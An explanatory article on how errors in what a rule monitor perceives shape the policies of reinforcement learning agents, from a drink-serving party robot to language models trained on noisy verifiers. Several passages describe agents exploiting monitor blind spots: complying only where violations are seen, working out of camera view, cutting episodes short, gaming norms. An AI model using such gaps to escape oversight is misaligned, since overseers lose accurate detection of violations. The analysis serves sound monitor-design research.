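# How errors in what a monitor perceives shape the behavior of the agents it constrains

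## What does a monitor of a learning agent do, and what must it perceive?

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that earn more of it. Engineers have used it to train board-game programs, robots and chatbots. The reward usually covers only the job itself, so training doesn't push the machine to follow the laws and manners that a person in the same job would follow. One remedy is to add a monitor, a separate system that observes events, judges whether the machine has broken a rule, and penalizes or blocks it. The monitor's judgments depend on what it perceives, and it can perceive wrongly. A camera system can mistake a woman of twenty for a girl of sixteen, or one guest for another, and the machine then learns from a verdict that misapplies the rule.

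### A robot that serves drinks

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, designed such a monitor and tried it on a simulated robot at a cocktail party. They named it after the device that owners in *Star Wars* fit to droids to limit what they can do. The robot moves around a room, picks up drinks and snacks, hands them to people, and earns a reward for each delivery. The bolt adds the rule that the robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors.

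The robot is the *agent*, a system that chooses actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers describe the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states (where the robot, the people and the bottles are), a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a function that gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards and samples them by acting. It tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

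Trained on its reward alone, the party robot learns to carry one item to any person by the shortest route. It could not follow the rule "exactly one drink each" even if it were rewarded for doing so, because the rule depends on what happened earlier, and the robot cannot tell the guests apart and its state holds no record of who received what.

### How the bolt works

The bolt has its own sensors, which extract identity, age and items received, while the robot's sensors extract positions and objects from the room. A monitor's *labelling function* is the part that turns raw observations into statements such as "this person is a minor". Nobody has to write down how the robot's features relate to the bolt's, because both describe the same room.

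A designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software can then translate the formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as each new set of labels arrives. For one guest, five states are enough: nothing served, drink served, snack served, both served, and rule broken. Serving a child lemonade moves the automaton from the first state to the second. Serving a child beer, or anyone a second drink, moves it to the broken state, which it cannot leave. For two guests, the automaton has seventeen states, one for each of the sixteen combinations of progress and one for a broken rule.

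Once the evening begins, the robot acts, the bolt reads the labels off the new scene, and the automaton advances. The bolt sends the robot only the automaton's current state and any reward that goes with it, not names or ages. The robot adds this reward to its own and treats the automaton's state as one more fact about its situation. Its policy now picks an action for each pair (*q*, *s*), where *q* is the automaton's state and *s* is what the robot observes. The *q* supplies the memory that the robot lacked, so it can act differently before and after a guest's first drink.

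The robot could learn not to serve beer to minors without access to anyone's age or anything in its state that represents "child". The guests in the experiment sat at tables in known, fixed positions, so the robot could learn that serving beer brings a reward at one table and not at the other.

The main theorem generalizes this. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning under a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning over the pairs (*q*, *s*), so standard algorithms can find an optimal policy even though the agent never observes the bolt's features. The automaton's next state depends only on its present state and the new labels, so the old labels drop out of the equation for a policy's value, and averaging over the new labels leaves an equation in *q* and *s* alone. This step requires that, once *q* and *s* are known, the old labels don't help in predicting what happens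 next. Fixed seating meets that condition. If the guests changed tables every evening, the robot could not work out from *q* and *s* where the minor was sitting, and its best available policy would be much worse.

An "optimal" policy is also only the one that earns the most reward, and it need not obey the bolt. The paper states that the method does not guarantee compliance during training, when the robot is still trying things out and may serve beer to the child. It does not guarantee strict compliance afterwards either, because a bolt may demand the impossible or its reward may be too small compared with the reward for the task. Verifying the finished policy would require a model of how the robot's actions change the bolt's features, and the method's appeal is that it doesn't need one. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects more broadly that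 methods that penalize forbidden actions give no assurance about what exactly the system has learned. Alcaraz also describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms much as other agents game their rewards.

### The premise of correct labels

The party experiment was small, with two guests and four deliveries, and ran in a simulator based on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had settled on a policy that satisfied the rule. The bolt took its labels from the simulator through virtual sensors, so it never mistook a child for an adult or one guest for the other. For a real party, the paper suggests in a footnote that a commercial service such as Microsoft's Face API could supply this information, but it doesn't otherwise discuss how a bolt would determine a guest's age. Microsoft has since withdrawn age inference from the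 service.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption that labels are correct. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, applied restraining bolts to agents that run on large neural networks and tested them in the game Pac-Man. They assume a correct labelling function, concede that this would be "a strong assumption in many real-world problems", and leave the labelling to another technique, such as object detection. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, report that most methods for learning reward machines, which are close relatives of the bolt's automaton, also assume perfect detection of every relevant event.

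Researchers who study how norms conflict can reasonably leave perception to others, but doing so changes what their theorems are about. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, treats each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) and proves that a policy that is optimal for every norm at once minimizes the discounted count of violations. The proof counts a violation each time the automaton visits its final state, and the automaton changes state according to the labels it receives. If a fallible classifier supplies those labels, the policy minimizes the violations the monitor registers, which may differ from the ones that actually occur.

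In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption and replaced the true labels with image classifiers, one for each label. They counted any score of 0.5 or more as "true", but the bolt penalized the agent for uncertainty when the score was between 0.5 and 0.9. Under one of their rules, an agent on a six-by-six grid had to pass through exactly one of two corners, the top-right or the bottom-left, once. Both detours earned the same bonus. The classifier for the top-right corner worked perfectly, while the one for the bottom-left never scored above 0.87, and the agent went through the top-right. The researchers had built in the penalty that produced this preference, and a toy grid is weak evidence for how robots behave. Still, the agent preferred one corner because of how the bolt perceived them, even though the rule treated them equally.

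*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that when developers use reinforcement learning to align language models, training shapes the system only by scoring its behavior, and the norm itself never appears in the objective. Training therefore cannot distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only where someone would notice a violation. In the party example, a robot that never serves minors and a robot that serves them only behind a pillar, out of the camera's view, look equally obedient in the monitor's records.

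### Penalty, budget and shield

The original bolt rewarded the agent for satisfying the rule. Neufeld and colleagues point out that an agent also satisfies a conditional rule when the condition never arises. For example, a robot rewarded for every moment in which no minor holds a beer can gain more reward by prolonging the party and serving nobody. Their version penalizes violations instead, and most of the analysis of monitor errors fits this form best.

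Under a *penalty*, the agent gains a task reward *g* each time it does its task and loses an amount *k* each time the monitor flags it, and it maximizes the difference. No action is strictly forbidden, so an agent keeps delivering if it gains more from a delivery than it expects to lose in penalties.

With a *budget*, the designer sets a limit *d* on the expected number of flags instead of a penalty for each one, and the agent maximizes its task reward within that limit. The limit holds on average, so the number of flags on a single evening can exceed it. De Giacomo and colleagues contrast their bolt with constrained policy optimization, a 2017 method of this kind that is meant to respect the constraint during training as well.

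A *shield* acts earlier, removing every action it predicts will break the rule before the agent chooses. It therefore needs a model of what each action will lead to, as well as the labels. If both are right, the agent commits no violations even while it is learning, which neither of the other methods can guarantee. Some newer shields allow for imperfect perception.

These methods differ less in what they perceive than in how they respond to it. One example is the "normative supervisor" in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), which translates labels and norms into logic and uses a theorem prover to check whether an action is forbidden. The supervisor's first version filtered out forbidden actions, much as a shield does, while the 2022 version lets the agent act and assigns a punishment afterwards. The labelling function has the same role in both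 versions, so its mistakes affect both.

The consequences of a mistake differ between these arrangements. Suppose the monitor mistakes an adult for a minor. Under a penalty, the robot loses *k* for serving wine it was allowed to serve. Under a budget, it uses up part of its allowance. Under a shield, the delivery never happens, so the robot collects no experience that could show the block was a mistake. If the monitor instead mistakes a minor for an adult, the robot loses nothing under any of these arrangements and collects its reward for the delivery.

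### Counting the errors

To illustrate the terms, suppose that over many parties the robot serves 1,000 alcoholic drinks, 100 of them to minors, and that the monitor judges each serving afterward.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol to a minor (violation) | 80 | 20 (missed violations) | 100 |
| Alcohol to an adult (permitted) | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
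| All servings | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

A *missed violation* is a violation that the monitor does not flag. The miss rate *m* is the share of violations it misses, here 20 of 100, or 0.20. A *false alarm* is a permitted event that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of permitted events it flags, here 90 of 900, or 0.10. Engineers who work with sensors often report the complements, *sensitivity* (1 − *m*) and *specificity* (1 − *f*).

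Different fields use the more familiar term "false positive" in opposite senses. For a smoke detector or a medical test, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm. In research on age checks, and on verifiers (programs that grade an AI model's answers), a positive is often something the system *accepts*, so a false positive is a missed violation, such as a child whom an age check lets through. A reader who applies one field's definition to the other's false-positive rate will mistake missed violations for false alarms, or the reverse.

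*Youden's index*, *J* = 1 − *m* − *f*, combines the two rates. In the example it is 0.70. A perfect monitor has a *J* of 1. A monitor with a *J* of 0 flags violations and permitted events at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about whether an event broke the rule. A monitor with a negative *J* flags permitted events at a higher rate than violations.

The *flag rate* is the share of all events of some kind, permitted or not, that the monitor flags. For alcoholic drinks it is 170 of 1,000, or 17%. If *v* is the share of events that are violations, the flag rate equals *f* + *J* × *v*, which here is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10. A robot that stopped serving minors altogether would therefore lower its flag rate only to 10%. If the designer allows 50 flags for every 1,000 drinks, that robot would still receive twice as many as allowed, and could stay within the limit only by serving adults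 less alcohol.

*m* and *f* alone are also not enough to determine how far to trust a single flag, because any detector's flags are less reliable when the event it detects is rarer. In the table, 80 of the 170 flags are correct, a little under half. Minors with beer are rare at most parties, and if minors received only 10 of the 1,000 drinks, the same monitor would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones. Parac and colleagues work through a case with a much better sensor, in which an agent looks for coffee machines on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have one. The sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, but when it reports coffee, the chance that there is any is about 65%.

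Besides age, the bolt must recognize individual people to enforce "exactly one drink". In a *false match*, it mistakes two guests for the same person, so the monitor counts the second guest's first drink as a second drink and raises a false alarm. In a *false non-match*, it fails to recognize a returning guest, so the monitor doesn't flag that guest's second drink.

The table also doesn't show where the errors fall. The 20 minors whom the monitor missed might have been scattered across the room and missed by chance. This is *random error*, where the probability of a mistake depends only on whether the event was really a violation. Or all 20 might have been at the one poorly lit table. This is *systematic error*, which depends on features of the event such as lighting, place or a person's appearance. The counts, *m*, *f* and *J* are the same in both cases, but only systematic error lets the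 robot learn that serving beer to minors at a particular table goes unpunished.

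## When do random errors leave the learned policy unchanged?

An agent whose monitor errs at random can still learn the policy it would have learned under a perfect monitor, and Youden's index largely determines whether it does. This is simplest to analyze when the monitor's verdict is the agent's only reward, so suppose the party robot earns nothing for its deliveries and loses 1 each time the monitor flags it.

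Write *r* for the reward a perfect monitor would give, which is 0 for a permitted event and −1 for a violation. The real monitor flags a permitted event with probability *f*, so the robot receives −*f* on average. It flags a violation with probability 1 − *m*, so the robot receives −(1 − *m*) on average. One line covers both cases:

expected reward = −*f* + *J* × *r*

With the monitor from the party example (*m* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1, *J* = 0.7), the robot's average penalty is 0.1 for a permitted serving and 0.8 for a violation. With a perfect monitor, the penalties would be 0 and 1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but a violation still carries the larger average penalty.

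Over a whole evening, if the monitor judges *N* events, of which *V* are violations, the robot's expected total is −*fN* − *JV*. As long as *N* is the same for every policy, their expected totals differ only if *V* differs. When *J* is above 0, the policy with the fewest violations earns the most, as it would under a perfect monitor. When *J* is 0, every policy earns the same. When *J* is below 0, the policy with the most violations earns the most.

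A useless monitor is therefore different from an inverted one, a distinction *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) draws for language models. Rewarding each answer by a fair coin flip gives right and wrong answers the same chance of reward (*J* = 0). Rewarding exactly the wrong answers (*J* = −1) still uses full information about which answers are right, so it gives the agent a clear signal to do the opposite of what was intended.

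### When the constant matters

The term −*fN* is harmless only if the agent cannot influence *N*. Suppose the rules also forbid the robot to leave before the party ends, and that a robot that stays will serve 20 drinks, all to adults. Under a perfect monitor, the robot stays, because staying brings no penalty and leaving brings a penalty of 1. Under the party monitor, the expected penalty is 20 × 0.1 = 2 for staying, all from false alarms, and only 0.8 for leaving. The best policy is now to leave, even though *J* is still 0.7. A robot that can work outside the camera's view has the same incentive to do so, because events that the monitor never judges bring no false alarms.

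Rewarding approved events instead of penalizing flagged ones reverses the incentive. If the monitor gives a reward of 1 for each event it lets pass, even a violation yields *m* on average, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode after it has run out of permitted things to do.

Whether errors change the best policy also depends on the number of possible reward levels. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, note that the best policy stays the same when the expected reward is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, and that this condition holds only in limited cases. It always holds with two reward levels and a positive *J*, since a straight line runs through any two points, but it can fail with three. For example, suppose the penalty should be 1 for serving a second drink and 3 for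 serving beer to a minor, and the monitor catches every second drink but only one in five servings to minors. The expected penalties are then 1 and 0.6, so the robot learns to treat serving a minor as the less serious violation.

### The surrogate reward and its price

A designer who knows *m* and *f* can undo the distortion. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a *surrogate reward*, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. For a monitor that should give 0 or −1, their formula becomes:

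- no flag: *f* / *J*
- flag: −(1 − *f*) / *J*

At the party, this gives a reward of 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ +0.143 for an event the monitor passes and −0.9 / 0.7 ≈ −1.286 for one it flags. The monitor passes a permitted serving nine times in ten, so the average reward for one is 0.9 × 0.143 − 0.1 × 1.286 = 0. It flags a violation eight times in ten, so the average reward for one is 0.2 × 0.143 − 0.8 × 1.286 = −1. Both averages match the true rewards. The constant is also gone, so the robot no longer gains by leaving early.

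Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action leads to, converges to the optimal policy when it trains on these surrogate values. It needs more experience to do so, because dividing by *J* restores the full gap between violations and permitted events but also magnifies the randomness of each verdict. The number of observations needed to tell two averages apart grows with the square of that randomness, so the paper's upper bound grows as 1/*J*². For the party monitor this is 1/0.49, or about 2.04 times the experience needed with a perfect monitor. The factor is about 11 at *J* = 0.3 and 100 at *J* = 0.1, and it is undefined at *J* = 0.

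The method also needs the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them during training by comparing repeated verdicts on the same action in the same state, which works only if the true reward there never varies. On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction in a setting closer to the party robot, where agents operate a computer and a vision-based judge decides whether they completed the task. A single pair of rates is not enough if the monitor errs more often on some guests than on others.

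### Language models and their verifiers

Most of the recent evidence on random errors comes from language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers a problem, a verifier program checks the answer, and the verdict is the only reward. A wrong answer corresponds to a violation here, so *m* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and *f* is the share of right answers that it rejects. Each answer gets one verdict, so the model can't change how often the verifier checks its answers.

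Many developers train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive result become more likely, and the others become less likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant and leaves *J*.

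Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for *p*, the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a problem. In its simplest form, the rate of change of *p* is:

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J* / *σ*) × *p*² (1 − *p*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on *m*, *f* and *p*. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction in which *p* tends to move. Bad answers die out when *J* is above 0 and take over when it is below 0. When *J* is 0, *p* has no tendency to move either way. The factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² makes learning slow when nearly all answers are bad or nearly all are good, and a model that never produces a good answer has none to reinforce.

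On this account, random errors change the rate of learning but not its outcome, provided *J* is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with *J* = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. The older bound, 1/*J*², would give a factor of 4. Their estimate is lower because the equation follows the average change over many answers and leaves out the chance fluctuations that the bound includes.

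They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped them at set rates. They trained five models per setting for 1,410 steps and tested them on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | *m* (bad answers accepted) | *f* (good answers rejected) | Problems solved | Change in points |
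|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction. The second row happens to use the party monitor's error rates, and there the model made nearly three quarters of the progress it made with perfect verdicts. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would eventually have caught up. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a *J* so close to 0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the training software contributed by scoring overlong answers as wrong, which would have raised *f* and lowered *J* further.

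### Equal *J*, unequal cost

In the two runs at *J* = 0.3, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the last stage of training, where *p* falls as 1/*t*² in their equation if *f* is 0 and as 1/*t* otherwise. But the faster decline would favor the verifier that never rejects a good answer, and that verifier did worse.

The start of training offers a better explanation. About 87% of the answers were wrong then. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards about 74% of all answers, which makes *σ* about 0.44. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 70% of right ones rewards about 4%, which makes *σ* about 0.19. Since the equation divides *J* by *σ*, it predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast under the second verifier. This rough calculation treats all problems as equally hard. It ranks the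 two *J* = 0.3 runs correctly but gets the sizes of the differences wrong, since it also predicts that the *J* = 0.7 run would start only as fast as the better *J* = 0.3 run.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same order in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. With clean verdicts, the model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. Rejecting 10% of right answers lowered the score to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8%, though *J* is 0.9 in both cases.

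When most behavior is permitted, the same equation implies that false alarms slow learning more than missed violations at the same rate. If the party robot trained with GRPO and broke the rule in 10% of its servings, *σ* would be about 0.17 for a monitor that missed 70% of violations and raised no false alarms. For a monitor that caught every violation but flagged 70% of permitted servings, *σ* would be about 0.44, and learning would be slower.

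### How much error training has tolerated

Flip rates are easy to misread because their effect on *J* depends on whether the errors go in one direction or both. Flipping a share *x* of all verdicts sets both *m* and *f* to *x*, so *J* = 1 − 2*x*. Flipping 40% leaves a *J* of 0.2, and flipping 50% leaves a *J* of 0. A verifier that makes 50% errors in only one direction still has a *J* of 0.5. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested one-sided random errors of 20% and 50% on models learning to add and subtract decimals. The errors mostly delayed learning, and final performance was similar.

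Results vary much more when errors are two-sided. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to over 70% on the MATH-500 benchmark. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, report that the model learned nothing when 50% were reversed, as expected at *J* = 0. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and it should only have learned more slowly.

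Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results of a whole group of answers at once. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within one point of clean training. At 30% the loss was about two points, and from 40% performance dropped substantially. These figures are imprecise because there were only 90 test problems. At the 20% rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

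El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, flipped verdicts on individual answers and found losses ranging from 0.2 to about 31 points. The worst came from Llama-3.2-1B at *J* = 0.1, which fell from 65.7% to 35.0% on school mathematics problems. Set side by side, results from these studies show how poorly *J* alone predicts the damage:

| Study | Model | What the researchers flipped | *J* | Clean score | Noisy score |
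|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 10% of groups | 0.8 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 10% of single answers | 0.8 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | single answers (*m* = 0.1, *f* = 0.2) | 0.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | single answers (*m* = 0.3, *f* = 0.4) | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
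| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | single answers (*m* = 0.3, *f* = 0.4) | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |

### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is whether the researchers flipped the verifier's verdicts on whole groups of answers or on single answers. GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group, so flipping every verdict in a group reverses the learning signal. The model then gets the correct signal most of the time and its exact opposite otherwise, and at a flip rate of *x* the average signal is 1 − 2*x* times the correct one. Flipping single answers instead mixes correct and reversed comparisons within a group. Plesner and colleagues found somewhat larger losses from these flips at the same rate, though from only one or two runs per setting.

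The answer also depends on the training procedure. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for drifting from its state before training. Random errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the KL penalty, so the model settles closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under a fixed KL penalty, training settles at a strictly lower accuracy with random errors than without them, however long it lasts. Rad and colleagues' equation gives a similar result when they add the penalty, but they ran their experiment without it. The claim that random errors change how fast the agent learns but not what it learns ("rate, not fate") therefore holds only when nothing besides the reward is shaping the policy.

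Random errors also do less harm when training uses clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) added random errors to each of ten features that a verifier checked. At an error rate of 15% per feature, about 80% of attempts contained at least one error, and the model reached a true reward of 0.678 with clipping and 0.083 without it. With clipping and a 5% error rate, it reached 0.821. The large losses that El Mansouri and colleagues report come from training without clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

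GRPO also cancels the surrogate reward's correction, which only shifts and rescales the rewards, because GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues show this with the party monitor's error rates (*m* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1). Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.4% with clean verdicts, 75.7% with noisy ones and 75.4% with the surrogate reward. When they also replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of its error-free value, the score rose to 77.9%.

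Some apparent tolerance of random errors has little to do with the verdicts. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and it again scored above 70%. Evidently, any reward that encouraged reasoning could have produced most of the improvement, so the model's success with 40% of verdicts flipped shows less about learning from bad verdicts than it seems to.

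Gupta and Joshi recount that rewards assigned by coin flip raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have *J* = 0, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause. Some think that clipping amplified Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code, while others suspect that it had seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that flawed rewards help only when a model is already good at the kind of task being trained. A robot learning the rules of a party from scratch would lack that existing skill.

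In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors depend on the content of the answer, so they are systematic and the formula with *J* doesn't cover them. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that models can tolerate random flips.

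These reassuring results may not fully apply to real verifiers. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. Most theories also assume that a verifier's mistakes are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, checked this on 24,998 groups of eight answers and found that mistakes cluster, with a correlation of 0.53 within a group. Gupta and Joshi caution that some of this clustering may arise only because all eight answers address the same problem, which may be difficult.

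## What happens when the monitor's penalties compete with a task reward?

A robot whose only reward is the monitor's verdict learns to obey as long as *J* is positive and the robot can't change how many events the monitor judges. If the robot is also rewarded for deliveries, a positive *J* is no longer enough to make it obey. When the penalty is small compared with the delivery reward, the robot learns to serve everyone, including minors, and accept the penalties. When the penalty is large, false alarms can lead it to stop serving alcohol even to adults.

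### Three possible policies

Suppose the robot earns *g* for each alcoholic drink it delivers and loses *k* each time the monitor flags a delivery. The monitor errs at random and judges only deliveries. For each guest, the robot can expect on average:

- *g* − *kf* from serving an adult
- *g* − *k*(1 − *m*) from serving a minor
- 0 from refraining

Even a robot that follows the rule incurs an expected penalty of *kf* on every delivery the monitor judges. Serving a minor raises the expected penalty to *k*(1 − *m*), which equals *kf* + *kJ*. Under a perfect monitor, the penalty would be zero for following the rule and *k* for breaking it. Errors therefore penalize permitted work and shrink the extra penalty for a violation from *k* to *kJ*.

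The robot serves adults if *g* is greater than *kf*, and minors if *g* is greater than *k*(1 − *m*). When *J* is positive, 1 − *m* is larger than *f*, which leaves three cases:

| *g* / *k* | Serves adults | Serves minors | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| below *f* | no | no | avoid the monitored activity |
| between *f* and 1 − *m* | yes | no | obey and work |
| above 1 − *m* | yes | yes | violate and pay |

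The middle range has a width of *J*. Under a perfect monitor it runs from 0 to 1, so any penalty larger than the task reward produces an obedient, working robot. Under the party monitor (*m* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1) it runs from 0.1 to 0.8. This three-way map is a new, unpublished derivation, although economists of law have used the factor *J* since the 1980s.

The map also assumes that the robot can treat minors and adults differently, as it can when they sit at fixed tables. A robot that can't tell them apart can only serve everyone or no one, so no penalty can make it serve adults while refusing minors. If a tenth of the drinks would go to minors, the monitor flags 17% of deliveries, so the robot serves everyone while *k* is below about 5.9 times *g* and no one above that.

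### Why a larger penalty can backfire

If *g* = 1 and *k* = 5, serving an adult yields an average net reward of 1 − 5*f*, which is negative when *f* exceeds 0.2. At *f* = 0.25, the robot loses an average of 0.25 per permitted delivery, so it stops serving wine. Missed violations have little effect at this penalty, because serving a minor yields a positive average reward only if *m* exceeds 0.8.

With *k* = 1.25, the weakness is missed violations instead. Serving a minor yields a net reward of 1 − 1.25(1 − *m*), which is positive once *m* exceeds 0.2. The penalty for serving adults is now small, and the agent would stop permitted work only if *f* exceeded 0.8.

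For the party monitor, the same robot passes through all three policies as the penalty grows:

| Penalty *k* | Average gain, adult | Average gain, minor | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | serves everyone |
| 1.25 | 0.875 | 0 | serves adults, indifferent about minors |
| 5 | 0.50 | −3.00 | serves adults only |
| 12 | −0.20 | −8.60 | serves no one |

A larger *k* makes serving minors less attractive, but it also raises the penalty for every false alarm, because the monitor can't limit the increase to real violations. For this monitor, the penalty has to be between 1.25 and 10 times the task reward.

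The miss rate *m* sets the lower limit on the penalty, *g* / (1 − *m*), and the false-alarm rate *f* sets the upper limit, *g* / *f*. Two monitors with the same *J* can therefore allow very different ranges of penalties. A monitor that misses 90% of violations and never raises a false alarm has a *J* of 0.1, and any penalty above 10*g* works. A monitor that catches every violation but flags 90% of permitted deliveries has the same *J*, but the penalty must fall between *g* and 1.11*g*.

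De Giacomo and colleagues state that the restraining bolt needs only the order of magnitude of the agent's own rewards to scale the rewards it adds, and they leave the choice of the right scale to other work. That estimate is enough when the bolt adds a penalty and the monitor is perfect, because a designer can choose a very large *k*. It may not be enough with the party monitor, where the highest workable penalty is only eight times the lowest. And if the best-paid delivery earns more than eight times as much as the worst-paid one, no single penalty makes the robot serve every adult and refuse every minor.

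Breaking the rule may also bring more reward than keeping it. Suppose the robot is carrying one glass of wine and can take it to a minor nearby or to an adult across the room, and the shorter trip brings an extra reward of *b*. The monitor evaluates either delivery, so *kf* applies to both and cancels out of the comparison, and the robot prefers the minor whenever *b* is greater than *kJ*. The designer needs a penalty above *b* / *J* to prevent the violation and below *g* / *f* to keep the robot working. Such a penalty exists only if *b* / *g* is less than *J* / *f*.

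That ratio is 7 for the party monitor, which leaves plenty of room, but it is 1 for a monitor with *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.3. If *g* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, a robot under the second monitor takes the wine to the minor when the penalty is below about 4.2 and delivers nothing when it is higher. It never serves the adult, even though *J* is 0.3.

### When the penalty adjusts itself

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can set a limit on violations and let the training software find the penalty. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) uses a standard rule for this. After each episode, the software compares the measured violations with the limit *d*. It raises the penalty if the agents exceeded the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if they stayed under.

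Shmueli and Shperberg measure violations without error. If a fallible monitor counted them instead, false alarms alone could keep an obedient robot over its budget, and the penalty per flag would keep rising. For the party monitor, serving an adult is no longer worthwhile once the penalty reaches 10. With a budget of one flag for an evening with 20 adults, the penalty hovers around 10 and the robot serves about ten of them. Raising the penalty beyond 1.25 does nothing more to protect minors, but the rule that adjusts it can't distinguish a false alarm from a violation.

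Shmueli and Shperberg observed the effect of an excessive penalty when they trained teams of agents to fight *StarCraft* battles of eight soldiers against eight. Each lost soldier counted as a cost, and if a battle ended with enemies still alive, the surviving soldiers generally did too.

| Price of cost | Battles won | Average cost (maximum 8) |
|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0 | 63% | 5.28 |
| fixed at 1 | 97% | 1.75 |
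| fixed at 5 | 0% | 8.00 |
| adjusted automatically, reached 8.28 | 0% | 8.00 |

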